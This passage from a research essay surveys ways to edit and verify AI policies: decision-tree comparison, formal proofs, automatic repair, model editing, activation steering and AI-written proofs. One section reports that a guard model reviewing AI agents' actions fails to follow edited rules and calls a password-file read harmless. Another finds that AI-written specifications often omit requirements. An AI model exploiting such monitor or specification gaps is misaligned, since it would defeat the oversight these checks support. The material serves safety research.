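After n runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 runs. A policy that failed in exactly 1% of runs would pass all 300 only 4.9% of the time. But if each run simulates a day, a 1% failure rate still means three or four failures a year.

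The loop weakens this bound because an owner who keeps revising until a version passes gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck. If ten versions each fail in 1% of runs, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass 300 runs without a failure. To keep that chance at 5%, the owner would need to require about 530 clean runs from each version.

Some failures are too rare for this kind of testing to find. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trained decision trees to balance a pole on a moving cart and picked six with near-perfect scores. Their software could not prove any of the six safe for 200 steps. One tree, made with VIPER, failed within that time, but only from 12 of 100 million randomly chosen starting positions. A thousand test runs would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start. A failure that rare would hardly matter in a single household robot,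 but among a million robots that each started ten times a day, about one a day would fail this way.

The bound also applies only to the kinds of situation that the simulator produces. If the simulator never produces a nap when the battery is low, three million runs will miss the fault in Edit C, just as 300 would. Replaying old logs doesn't solve this, because they contain only states that the old policy reached. If a simulator has no randomness and always starts from the same arrangement, all 300 runs will be identical and provide no more evidence than one.

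### Comparing the two versions

Software can compare two decision trees exactly without running them. Each leaf covers the situations that meet all the conditions on the path to it. The software takes every pair of leaves, one from the old tree and one from the new, and combines their conditions. If the conditions contradict each other, no situation reaches both leaves, and the software skips the pair. If the two leaves have the same action, nothing has changed for the situations they share. The remaining pairs are a complete list of the sets of situations where the policies differ.

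Take the heating tree whose owner raised the cold-weather threshold from 5°C to 10°C. Below the threshold, it heats to 21 if anyone is home and to 12 if not. Above it, the heating is off if a window is open and set to 18 otherwise. Both versions have four leaves, which makes 16 pairs. Eight are contradictory and four have matching actions, which leaves these:

| Outside | Anyone home? | Window | Old action | New action |
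|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10°C | Yes | Closed | Heat to 18 | Heat to 21 |
| 5 to 10°C | Yes | Open | Off | Heat to 21 |
| 5 to 10°C | No | Closed | Heat to 18 | Heat to 12 |
| 5 to 10°C | No | Open | Off | Heat to 12 |

The resident wanted only the first row. The other three are side effects, and the resident can see them before the weather turns cold. The list doesn't show how often each situation occurs, but the software could estimate that from logs.

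A computer can easily compare larger trees. Two versions of the 769-node Pong tree have 385 leaves each, which gives about 148,000 pairs of leaves to check. It is less certain that a person can use the result.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program Differences*, describe software that compares two home-automation programs. It represents a home as a set of states, such as "Alice asleep, front door locked". In each state that both programs can reach, it tries every possible event and records where the outcomes differ. In one example, the first program relocks the front door only if Alice is asleep and it is night, while the second relocks it if either is true. The software finds that they differ when somebody unlocks the door while Alice is asleep during the day or awake at night. A third program has different rules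 from the second but behaves identically, so the software lists no differences, although a text comparison would highlight several lines.

The researchers gave 107 people six tasks, such as deciding which modified program still kept exactly one of three windows open. Just over half the participants had some technical background. Each person used one of five screens. Two showed the rules themselves, either plainly or with differences in the text highlighted. The other three showed differences in behaviour:

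- Flowcharts showed each situation in which the outcomes differed.
- A questionnaire asked which outcome the person wanted in each of those situations and then scored the programs against the answers.
- A list of properties showed what each program guaranteed, for example that the door is always locked when Alice is asleep.

| Task | Screens that did significantly better than the plain rules |
|---|---|
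| Two tasks with short programs | None |
| Long programs with redundant rules | Flowcharts, questionnaire, properties |
| One window open at a time | Flowcharts, questionnaire |
| Choosing among 27 programs | None |
| One appliance on at a time | Questionnaire, properties |

Showing behaviour therefore helped mainly when the programs were too complicated to compare by reading. It took people no longer, but the tasks were still hard, and participants averaged 2.9 correct answers out of six. Zhao and colleagues chose the tasks to bring out the strengths of different screens, so the results don't show how often such a tool would help at home.

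People's confidence didn't vary with the screen they used, even though their accuracy did. In one of the simple tasks, the software couldn't derive any properties for either program, and a few participants misread the empty screen as meaning that the programs were the same.

The outcome screens stop at the step where two programs start to act differently, so for Edit C they would not show the run that ends in the hallway.

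### Previewing the effect on performance

If experts have already labelled some cases, software can also estimate whether an edit would make the results better or worse. *RuleEdit* (Lee and Teo, 2026) offers this kind of preview to people who assess how well stroke patients move. A neural network grades videos of patients raising a hand to the mouth, and a few simple rules grade the same movements by comparing measurements with cut-offs. Users can choose rules and change their cut-offs. The system averages the probabilities from the rules and the network, so an edit can change a grade without altering the network. Before users commit to an edit, the screen shows the projected change in the system's performance.

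The 21 participants were nine therapists with experience in stroke rehabilitation and 12 other health workers and students. In the first part of the study, they graded videos before and after seeing the AI's answer. When the screen showed the AI's grade, confidence and explanation, their accuracy rose from 67.7% to 69.7%. When it also flagged cases in which the rules disagreed with the network, their accuracy rose from 67.9% to 82.0%. With the flags, participants accepted 38% of the AI's wrong grades, compared with 58% without them.

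This large improvement in decisions came from warnings about the AI's existing mistakes. Nobody had edited anything yet, so it isn't evidence that the preview helps.

When participants made edits in the second part, they always saw the projected performance, so the study can't show whether seeing it helps. In one condition, they also saw a map of how patients' cases would regroup after the edit. Edits made with the map improved performance for the patient concerned by 36.4%, compared with 11.5% for edits made without it. But when Lee and Teo pooled the edits and applied them across patients, those made with the map lowered performance by 5.1% relative to the original model, while those made without it raised performance by 2.4%.

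The map may have led people to fit their edits too closely to one patient, making the policy work less well for patients who move differently. Each preview also covered only one proposed edit, so it couldn't show what many people's edits would do together. If several members of a household or clinic edit the same policy, the software has to check the combined result as well as each edit.

### Proving that a rule always holds

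A proof covers every run that a model of the world allows, including those no tester would think of. To prove that a decision tree obeys a safety rule, software can express the tree, the model of the world and the rule as inequalities, then give them to a solver, a program that searches for numbers that satisfy them all.

Suppose the cleaning robot's battery is at b percent and its charger is d steps away. Each step uses 1%, and no place in the house is more than 15 steps from the charger. Below 20%, the robot heads for the charger. The safety rule is that it must always have enough power to get back, so b must be at least d. The solver looks for a situation that satisfies the rule now and breaks it one step later, when the values are b′ and d′:

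```
safe now:             b ≥ d  and  d ≤ 15
below 20%, docking:   b′ = b − 1  and  d′ = d − 1
20% or more:          b′ = b − 1  and  d′ ≤ d + 1  and  d′ ≤ 15
broken next:          b′ < d′
```

While the robot is docking, b and d fall together, so b′ can't drop below d′. When the battery is at 20% or more, b′ is at least 19 and d′ is at most 15. Once the robot is on its charger, the battery only rises. So no numbers satisfy all the constraints, which means no single step can break the rule. A robot that starts out safe therefore stays safe.

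Edit B passes the same check because it leaves the battery test at the top. Under Edit C, the robot can also wander during naps when the battery is below 20%. The solver's solution is the counterexample the owner needs to see: the baby is asleep, the battery is at 15% and the charger is 15 steps away. One step later, the robot has 14% left and may still be 15 steps from the charger.

Bastani and colleagues applied this kind of argument to their 31-node tree in simplified Pong. They used a solver called Z3 to check whether a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always comes back up within a fixed number of steps. If it does, the paddle must have hit it, and the same reasoning applies to every later bounce. The solver first found a counterexample, the missed ball near the edge of the screen. After the researchers added their test at the top of the tree, the solver proved that the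 edited tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds. The researchers went through the main steps of an edit-and-verify loop, but they were experts who could work out from the counterexample what to change.

Bastani and colleagues proved less about their other trees. For a tree that balanced a pole on a cart, they proved safety for only the first ten steps and with simplified physics. All six trees that König and colleagues selected for their own pole-balancing task also passed a ten-step check, but the researchers later found that two of them could fail. For the real Atari version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues had no equations for how the game moves, so they couldn't prove that the tree wins.

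König and colleagues extended the proofs by following whole groups of states at once. Their software starts with every allowed starting position, splits this group wherever the tree would choose different actions, and calculates where each piece could be one step later. It repeats this until a piece reaches an unsafe state or the time limit runs out. The software rounds each piece outwards to keep the shapes simple. A "safe" result is still a proof, but the software could warn an owner about a harmless edit. The number of pieces grows with the size of the tree and the number of features, and in the pole-balancing task the software often ran out of memory before step 200.

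Some checks need no model of the world. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes checks of single decisions from checks of whole runs. For the robot, a single-decision rule could be "always dock when the battery is below 20%". Software can check this by looking at the leaves the policy can reach when the battery is that low, and Edit C would fail. These checks require less computation and are more mature, but they can miss failures that build up over many steps, each of which looks acceptable. Someone also has to know that docking at 20% keeps the robot from getting stranded.

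### Repairing the policy automatically

A counterexample shows that something is wrong but leaves the user to fix it. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AutoTap*, built software that changes home-automation rules until they satisfy a property the user has stated. Someone who wants to keep the rain out might write "IF it begins to rain, THEN close the window". This fails if somebody opens the window later, while it is still raining. With AutoTap, the user can instead state that the window should never be open while it is raining, and the software produces two rules:

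```
IF rain starts WHILE the window is open, THEN shut the window
IF somebody opens the window WHILE rain is falling, THEN shut it
```

AutoTap maps the possible states of the relevant devices and the events that lead from one state to another. For each event that leads from an acceptable state to a forbidden one, it either adds a rule that immediately moves the home out of the forbidden state or narrows an existing rule that caused the problem. It leaves all other events alone, so the window can still open in dry weather.

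The researchers designed the interface after asking 71 owners of smart devices what should always or never be true in their homes. Seven sentence templates covered nearly all the answers, so users can build a property from menus.

In a second study, 78 people each worked on seven tasks from a set of 14, either by writing rules or by stating properties. People who stated properties were correct more often in all 14 tasks, and the difference was statistically significant in five. Properties helped most when a goal needed several rules. One task was to stop a robot vacuum from getting caught on the cord of an open curtain. Fewer than 5% of the people who wrote rules wrote both of the rules it needed, while more than 55% of those who stated a property got it right. A common mistake in stating the property was to choose "always occur together" instead of "never", which would start the vacuum whenever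 somebody opened the curtain.

These tasks came from wishes that people had expressed as properties, which probably favoured AutoTap. Even so, nobody fully solved one of the tasks, which required two properties. Participants also rated the property interface slightly less usable than the rule interface, though the difference could be due to chance.

The user study tested how well people state what they want, not how well they judge repairs. To test repair, the researchers broke working programs in 25 ways, and AutoTap made 23 of the broken programs satisfy the stated property again. It undid the actual damage in only 13 of those cases. The other ten repaired programs still differed from the originals in ways the property didn't cover.

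Automatic repair of a learned tree can have a similar drawback. König and colleagues retrained their trees from situations that led to counterexamples. In a task where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, 53 of 60 attempts ended with a proof that the car always reaches the top in time, compared with 46 of 60 when retraining began from ordinary starting positions. In the pole-balancing task, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 64 to at least 93, but the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. The researchers suggest that the score fell because retraining covered only the first 200 steps, while the score counted 500.

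*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) points out that a repair may also have to change a decision well before the visible failure. The robot that stops in the hallway made its mistake when it passed the charger. A user who sees only where it stopped may not understand why the repair changes an earlier decision, so a repaired policy should go through the comparison in step 3 like any other edit.

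### The rule and the model

Every check needs somebody to specify what counts as a failure. AutoTap's two rules keep the rain out, but if the kitchen fills with smoke on a wet day, they will close the window that the resident has just opened. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a property may not reflect what its author wants, and people are poor at judging whether a specification rules out every bad outcome. A manufacturer could write and test general rules, such as the one about running out of power, but owners would still have to write the rules that depend on their particular household.

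A useless policy can also satisfy a safety rule. For example, a robot that never leaves its charger will never run out of power in the hallway. The list of differences would reveal such an edit, because every cleaning situation would appear on it.

Proofs and simulations also depend on how accurately they describe the world. AutoTap assumes that devices carry out commands immediately and without fail, so its guarantee doesn't hold if the window's motor jams. The proof for the cleaning robot assumes that each step uses 1% of the battery. If each step uses 2% of an old battery, a robot that turns back at 19% from 15 steps away needs 30% to get home. The developer could repeat the proof with the higher figure, which would require the robot to turn back whenever it has less than 32%, leaving it less time to clean. But no battery threshold will help if somebody closes the door between the robot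 and its charger, and the solver can't find that problem unless the model includes doors.

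## Can editing and checking keep up with more capable systems?

The policies that people have edited and software has checked so far are mostly small. A policy that handles more kinds of situation usually needs more tests, and each extra level of tests doubles the number of leaves in a full tree. A full tree that is d tests deep has 2ᵈ leaves:

| Depth | Leaves | Time to read them at 10 seconds each | Pairs of leaves in a comparison of two versions |
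|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | Under 3 minutes | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 3 hours | About 1 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | About 73 working weeks | About 1.1 trillion |

Learned trees are rarely full, but they can still be far too big to read. The tree VIPER made for the simulated running robot had about 4,900 leaves.

Predicting a single decision stays easy, because even the deepest tree in the table applies at most 20 tests to any one situation. Judging the whole policy gets harder, because a test halfway down that tree has about a thousand leaves below it, and an editor who changes the test would have to consider them all. Software can compare the policy before and after an edit without checking most branches, since the edit leaves them unchanged, but the list of differences may still be too long to read.

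### What grouping hides

Grouping small actions into errands and raw data into facts, as in the kitchen trees, delays the problem. A designer can also stack small trees, so that each leaf of one leads to another tree. Five layers of trees four tests deep match the depth of one tree 20 tests deep, and each small tree has at most 16 leaves. But if every leaf above the bottom layer leads to its own tree, the stack contains 69,905 trees.

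Designers reuse parts to keep the number down. The cleaning robot might have one "return to charger" routine that it runs when the battery is low, when the bin is full and when the owner calls it off. If the owner makes the routine slower and quieter because it wakes the baby, the robot also moves more slowly when its battery is nearly empty. The edit looks local on the screen, and the routine doesn't list the places that use it.

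Grouped features also hide mistakes in how their values are computed. A neural network probably works out the answer to "Baby asleep?" from a camera or a microphone. If the network misses a baby under a blanket, the robot vacuums beside the cot even though the owner's rule is correct. The owner can't fix this by editing the tree, and a proof about the tree would cover only what the robot does when the network's output is correct.

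More capable systems tend to do more of their work inside such features and routines. To keep part of a large model editable, developers have tried putting a readable formula on top of it, giving it written rules, and changing the network directly.

### A readable formula on top of a language model

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, describe a system that turns a language model's judgement into a short formula. For a loan decision, the model first lists factors that matter, such as stable employment, each of which is either true or false. The software then asks the model about up to 256 combinations of factors, and the model answers in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely". From these answers, the software estimates both a weight for each factor and the number that each phrase stands for. The result is

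```
z = base + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + terms for pairs of factors
chance of approval = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))
```

where each f is 1 if the factor is true and 0 if not. For a new applicant, the language model decides which factors are true. If the application doesn't settle a factor, the model fills it in 50 times with plausible values, and the software averages the results.

A weight is hard to interpret by itself, so users edit a factor's influence. This is the average change in the chance of approval when the factor goes from false to true, taken over every combination of the others. In one loan model, stable employment had an influence of 28 percentage points, credit history 22 and collateral 14. A user can ask for factor B to have ρ times the influence of factor A, and the software finds new weights that

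```
minimise    the sum of (new influence − old influence)²
            over all factors except A and B
subject to  influence of B = ρ × influence of A
            average z stays the same
```

This is a precise version of "change as little else as possible", but it limits changes in average influence, not changes in decisions. Suppose a loan officer raises the weight of collateral by 1. In the simplest case, half of all combinations include collateral, so the average of z rises by 0.5 and the software lowers the base by 0.5 to compensate. Applicants with collateral gain 0.5, and those without it lose 0.5. An applicant without collateral whose z was 0.3 falls from a 57% chance of approval to 45%, although the officer may only have wanted to help applicants with collateral. The formula also sets only the ratio between A and B. If an officer wants collateral to matter as much as credit history,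 the software might make credit history matter less.

Edits to the formula are exact. When He and colleagues removed a factor, its effect on the formula's output dropped to zero, whereas telling language models to ignore a factor reduced its influence by only 6% to 43%. But a removed factor may still affect the formula's other inputs. If an application doesn't mention savings, the language model guesses them from the rest of the application, which may include the credit history that the user has just excluded.

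Using the formula didn't lower accuracy overall. With Qwen-3, a 32-billion-parameter model, IDEA averaged 78.6% on five sets of decisions. The same model reached at most 73.2% when it answered directly, and the larger GPT-5.2 reached 77.9%. Both models are old by late 2026, so these results don't show how a readable formula would compare with current ones. When He and colleagues replaced the formula with a small neural network that used the same factors, accuracy rose by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance.

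That comparison doesn't account for anything the factors leave out. For loans, three credit analysts listed nine factors and the language model listed seven, with six on both lists. The model left out the applicant's history with the bank, the regional economy and the quality of any guarantor. In one case, it was too cautious about an applicant who had been a customer for 15 years. In a share-price forecast, it gave the price an 81% chance of rising because no factor covered the warning signs in the options market, and the price fell. A user can't correct the weight of a missing factor without first adding the factor, and the software then has to learn the formula again.

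He and colleagues also had experts correct 100 of IDEA's wrong decisions by removing or adding factors. The edits fixed 38, while giving a language model equivalent advice in words fixed 12. Every decision had only two possible answers and all 100 were wrong, so any edit that flipped the answer counted as a success. The experiment didn't measure how many correct decisions the same edits would have made wrong. The editors were subject experts, so a borrower or a new bank clerk might do worse.

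### Rules that a model reads

Anyone who can write can edit a written rule, and a model that reads rules can apply them to situations that no fixed list of factors covers. But the model may not follow the edited rule.

*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small language model that reviews AI agents' actions before they take effect. The model gives separate answers on whether an action complies with the written rule and whether it is safe. The researchers changed rules such as who may receive a file and how long to keep data. The correct answer changed with the rule for 30 actions and stayed the same for 30 controls.

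| Answer | Followed the rule change | Right about the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Complies or violates | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Safe or unsafe | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

In one test, the researchers cut the time limit for keeping data from 90 days to 30. The compliance answer still approved all six actions that now broke the limit. The safety answer correctly changed to "unsafe" for those six, but it was also "unsafe" for six other actions that kept data for only 14 days, which both versions of the rule allowed. It had been wrong about these 14-day actions before the edit too, so the edit didn't cause those errors. An organisation that checked only one of the two answers would be misled about whether its edit had worked.

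Edits to the list of categories went worse. The model sorted 23 of 24 actions correctly with the original list, 20 after the researchers renamed categories, and 18 after they only reversed the order of the list. When they split a category into finer ones, it got 20 right but missed all four actions that needed the new distinction, labelling the reading of a password file, for example, as harmless.

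The guard also uses a tree to find the right set of rules. The tree looks like an interpretable policy, but the model itself, a neural network, picks the branch at each step. Adding an intermediate heading to the tree cut correct choices among cybersecurity cases from 40 of 50 to 22. In an ordinary decision tree, the same edit would change nothing if every situation still reached the same leaf.

Researchers made all these edits and wrote the test cases themselves. They tested only one version of one two-billion-parameter model, and larger models may well follow edited rules more reliably. But the problem extends beyond this guard. *SingGuard* (2026) warns that adding a new policy to the prompt of a model like its own doesn't guarantee that the model adapts to it. To address this, its developers widen a rule, add an exemption or change the rule's priority, then work out the correct answer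 again for the same example and train the model on the result. Because only some answers change, the model is trained both to follow an edit and to leave unaffected cases alone.

### Changing the network itself

A third option is to edit the numbers inside the network. Most research on this changes single facts, such as whom somebody married. Published success rates were close to 96%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six methods under more realistic conditions and found an average of 38.5%. Earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer word by word and cut off its output at the length of that answer, so a model that gave the right name and then contradicted itself would have passed. After 1,000 edits in a row, the success rate under the more realistic conditions was about 10%.

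The usual tests can also miss the side effects. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, made 1,000 edits to a seven-billion-parameter model and then asked it about unedited facts. With the gentlest method, the model's score on a general knowledge test did not change, but the edits made it worse at judging what to believe. When each question came with one correct document, one outdated one and one misleading one, its accuracy fell from 59% to 47%. The model also got worse at predicting ordinary text, which is a broad measure of performance, so a thorough tester would have had a warning. In three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tried, the edits reduced the general knowledge score to the level of guessing, while results on the standard tests of the edits themselves still looked fine.

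Newer methods do less damage. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports stable results on six general tasks, including writing code, and only a slight loss in text prediction between 200 and 1,000 edits. *ManiEdit* (2026) kept a model near its original level on language tasks after 500 edits, whereas the scores of models edited with two older methods had fallen almost to zero after 100. Severe damage is therefore avoidable on the abilities that researchers think to measure, but Anand's result is a reason to keep looking for others. The alternative is to give the model the new information in a document without changing the network, which *MedKIT* (2026) found had no effect on general abilities. This works only if the model relies on what the document says.

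For a non-expert, a slider marked "cautious" or "brief" would be much easier to use than any of these methods. Activation steering makes such sliders possible. While the model runs, software adds a fixed pattern to its internal signals:

```
new signal = old signal + strength × direction for the concept
```

The slider sets how strongly a model is steered towards one behaviour, but steering can change other behaviours too. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects by steering three models towards about 50 behaviours each and having another model score the output on 67. On average, steering one behaviour significantly shifted between 22 and 33 others. The typical shift was about a quarter of a point on a four-point scale, and steering with random patterns had almost no effect. The side effects can also be asymmetric. In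 one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

Software could warn users about some side effects. Ong and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the major side effects they flagged, without steering the model. A slider could therefore come with a forecast, but the forecast would get the direction wrong about a quarter of the time. Fixed tests can also miss side effects. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that a setting could pass every test meant to protect the model's abilities and still weaken other abilities.

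*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) applies sliders like these to writing style. Its software generates several drafts, finds the main ways they differ, and gives each a labelled slider. Sixteen people found the software less demanding and frustrating than typing instructions, and felt about as successful. Fifteen said they wouldn't have thought of asking for the same changes. The study provides little evidence about whether it would be safe to adjust a robot's or an assistant's behaviour this way. A writer can read the whole draft after each adjustment and put the slider back, but someone adjusting a robot or an assistant will see only a few of the situations that the slider affects.

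Orgad and colleagues point out that these methods also require specialised knowledge and access to a model's internals, which is unavailable for many of the most capable models. They add that ordinary instructions or further training often steer a language model better.

### When AI does the checking

More capable AI also reduces the work needed for checking. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. Until recently, the main obstacle was the work of writing the proof. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, removed the proofs from the core of Iris, a framework for verifying programs that do several things at once, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write new ones. It proved all 4,257 statements without expert help, in an average of about five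 minutes each. The hardest took under five hours, while a difficult proof can take an expert days. Earlier automatic systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the statements in their own tests, most of which were easier.

The model could have seen many of the original proofs in training, but it also proved all 72 statements in a set with no existing proofs in that checker's language. AI agents have since applied the same skills to changing software. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) reports agents that rewrite programs to run faster and prove that the new versions are still correct.

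A proof takes so few resources here that an edit-and-verify loop could attempt one after every edit. The loop could also routinely prove that the edit changed nothing outside the target cases, which requires no list of possible harms. This check would immediately rule out Edit C for the cleaning robot. It wouldn't catch a harmful edit whose changes all lie within the target cases, so the software also needs a safety rule.

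Somebody also has to choose what to prove. In *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, a project in which an AI agent wrote many of the proofs, the researchers (2026) say that what remains for the human reviewer is to check that the theorems express the intended properties. AI is much worse at this part. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 500 real software problems to fix:

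- On its own, it produced fixes that passed the hidden tests for 85% of the problems. Only 58% also survived a determined search for inputs on which they went wrong.
- When it had a correct formal specification, about 95% passed the tests, and nearly all of those also passed verification.
- When it had to write its own specification first, it did no better than without one.

Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. Most of the faulty ones were right about the parts of the program they covered but left out something the problem required. A specification for the robot consisting only of "never vacuum while the baby sleeps" would have the same fault. A proof checker would confirm that Edit C satisfies this specification.

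A "verified" program may therefore have been checked for very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an existing system for generating verified programs and found that the checker accepted 99.1% of its output on a standard set of tasks. About 95% of the accepted programs made no formal promise about their results, so the checker had confirmed only basic properties, such as that the program would finish. Only 1.9% referred to a separately stated specification, though this slightly understates how many made meaningful promises, because a program can also state one in its own text. Even in the researchers' own system, which always requires a link to a specification, between 11% and 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests. A specification can require only that the largest number in the list be at least zero, and a program that always answers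 zero will satisfy it.

The owner of a household robot couldn't read any of these specifications and would rely on a plain-language explanation. If the same system writes the edit, chooses the property to prove and explains it, one misunderstanding can affect the edit, the property and the explanation, and the proof will still be valid. People would have trouble noticing the mistake, since inaccurate comments made programmers more confident in wrong assertions.

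A safer design would ask the owner about concrete cases, as the tool PICK does, and have software derive those cases from the formal property instead of from the explanation. An answer that conflicts with the property would then reveal a bad translation.

### Should high-stakes decisions stay readable?

One response is to let capable models do most of the work but require a readable policy wherever a mistake could do serious harm. The proof about the robot's battery is a good argument for this, because it holds however the robot chooses its actions while the battery is above the threshold. Any model, however capable, could control the robot during that time. Only one line of the policy has to stay readable, and it needn't grow as the model improves.

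Readable policies aren't always weaker than opaque ones. Programs written by a language model beat neural networks at StarCraft, and IDEA was more accurate than the language model it was built on.

The case against is that many high-stakes decisions can't be reduced to a simple measurement like a battery level. In fine physical control, such as moving a robot hand, a readable program scored half as much as a neural network. A doctor may judge from a scan or a patient's manner, and a readable rule can use these only if another network first turns them into features, so part of the system is still unreadable. Lost accuracy also does harm. For example, if a hospital chose a readable model that missed more cases of sepsis, some patients would be harmed.

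A more capable system can also do more things that a rule doesn't cover. If a robot can only vacuum, its owner can keep it from waking the baby by forbidding vacuuming during naps. A robot that can also wash carpets and move furniture could obey that rule and still wake the baby. The owner could forbid noise instead, but then the robot would probably need a neural network to judge what counts as noise.

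The case for a readable limit is strongest when a few reliable measurements reveal the danger and some action is always safe, such as docking, stopping or calling a person. Manufacturers could fix such limits and let owners edit only the preferences that operate within them. Decisions about loans and medical treatment lack an action that is always safe, because refusing a loan or delaying treatment can be as harmful as the opposite mistake. A readable layer can still help people find and challenge a bad reason for these decisions, but whoever chooses it has to measure how many decisions it gets wrong that a less readable model would have got right.
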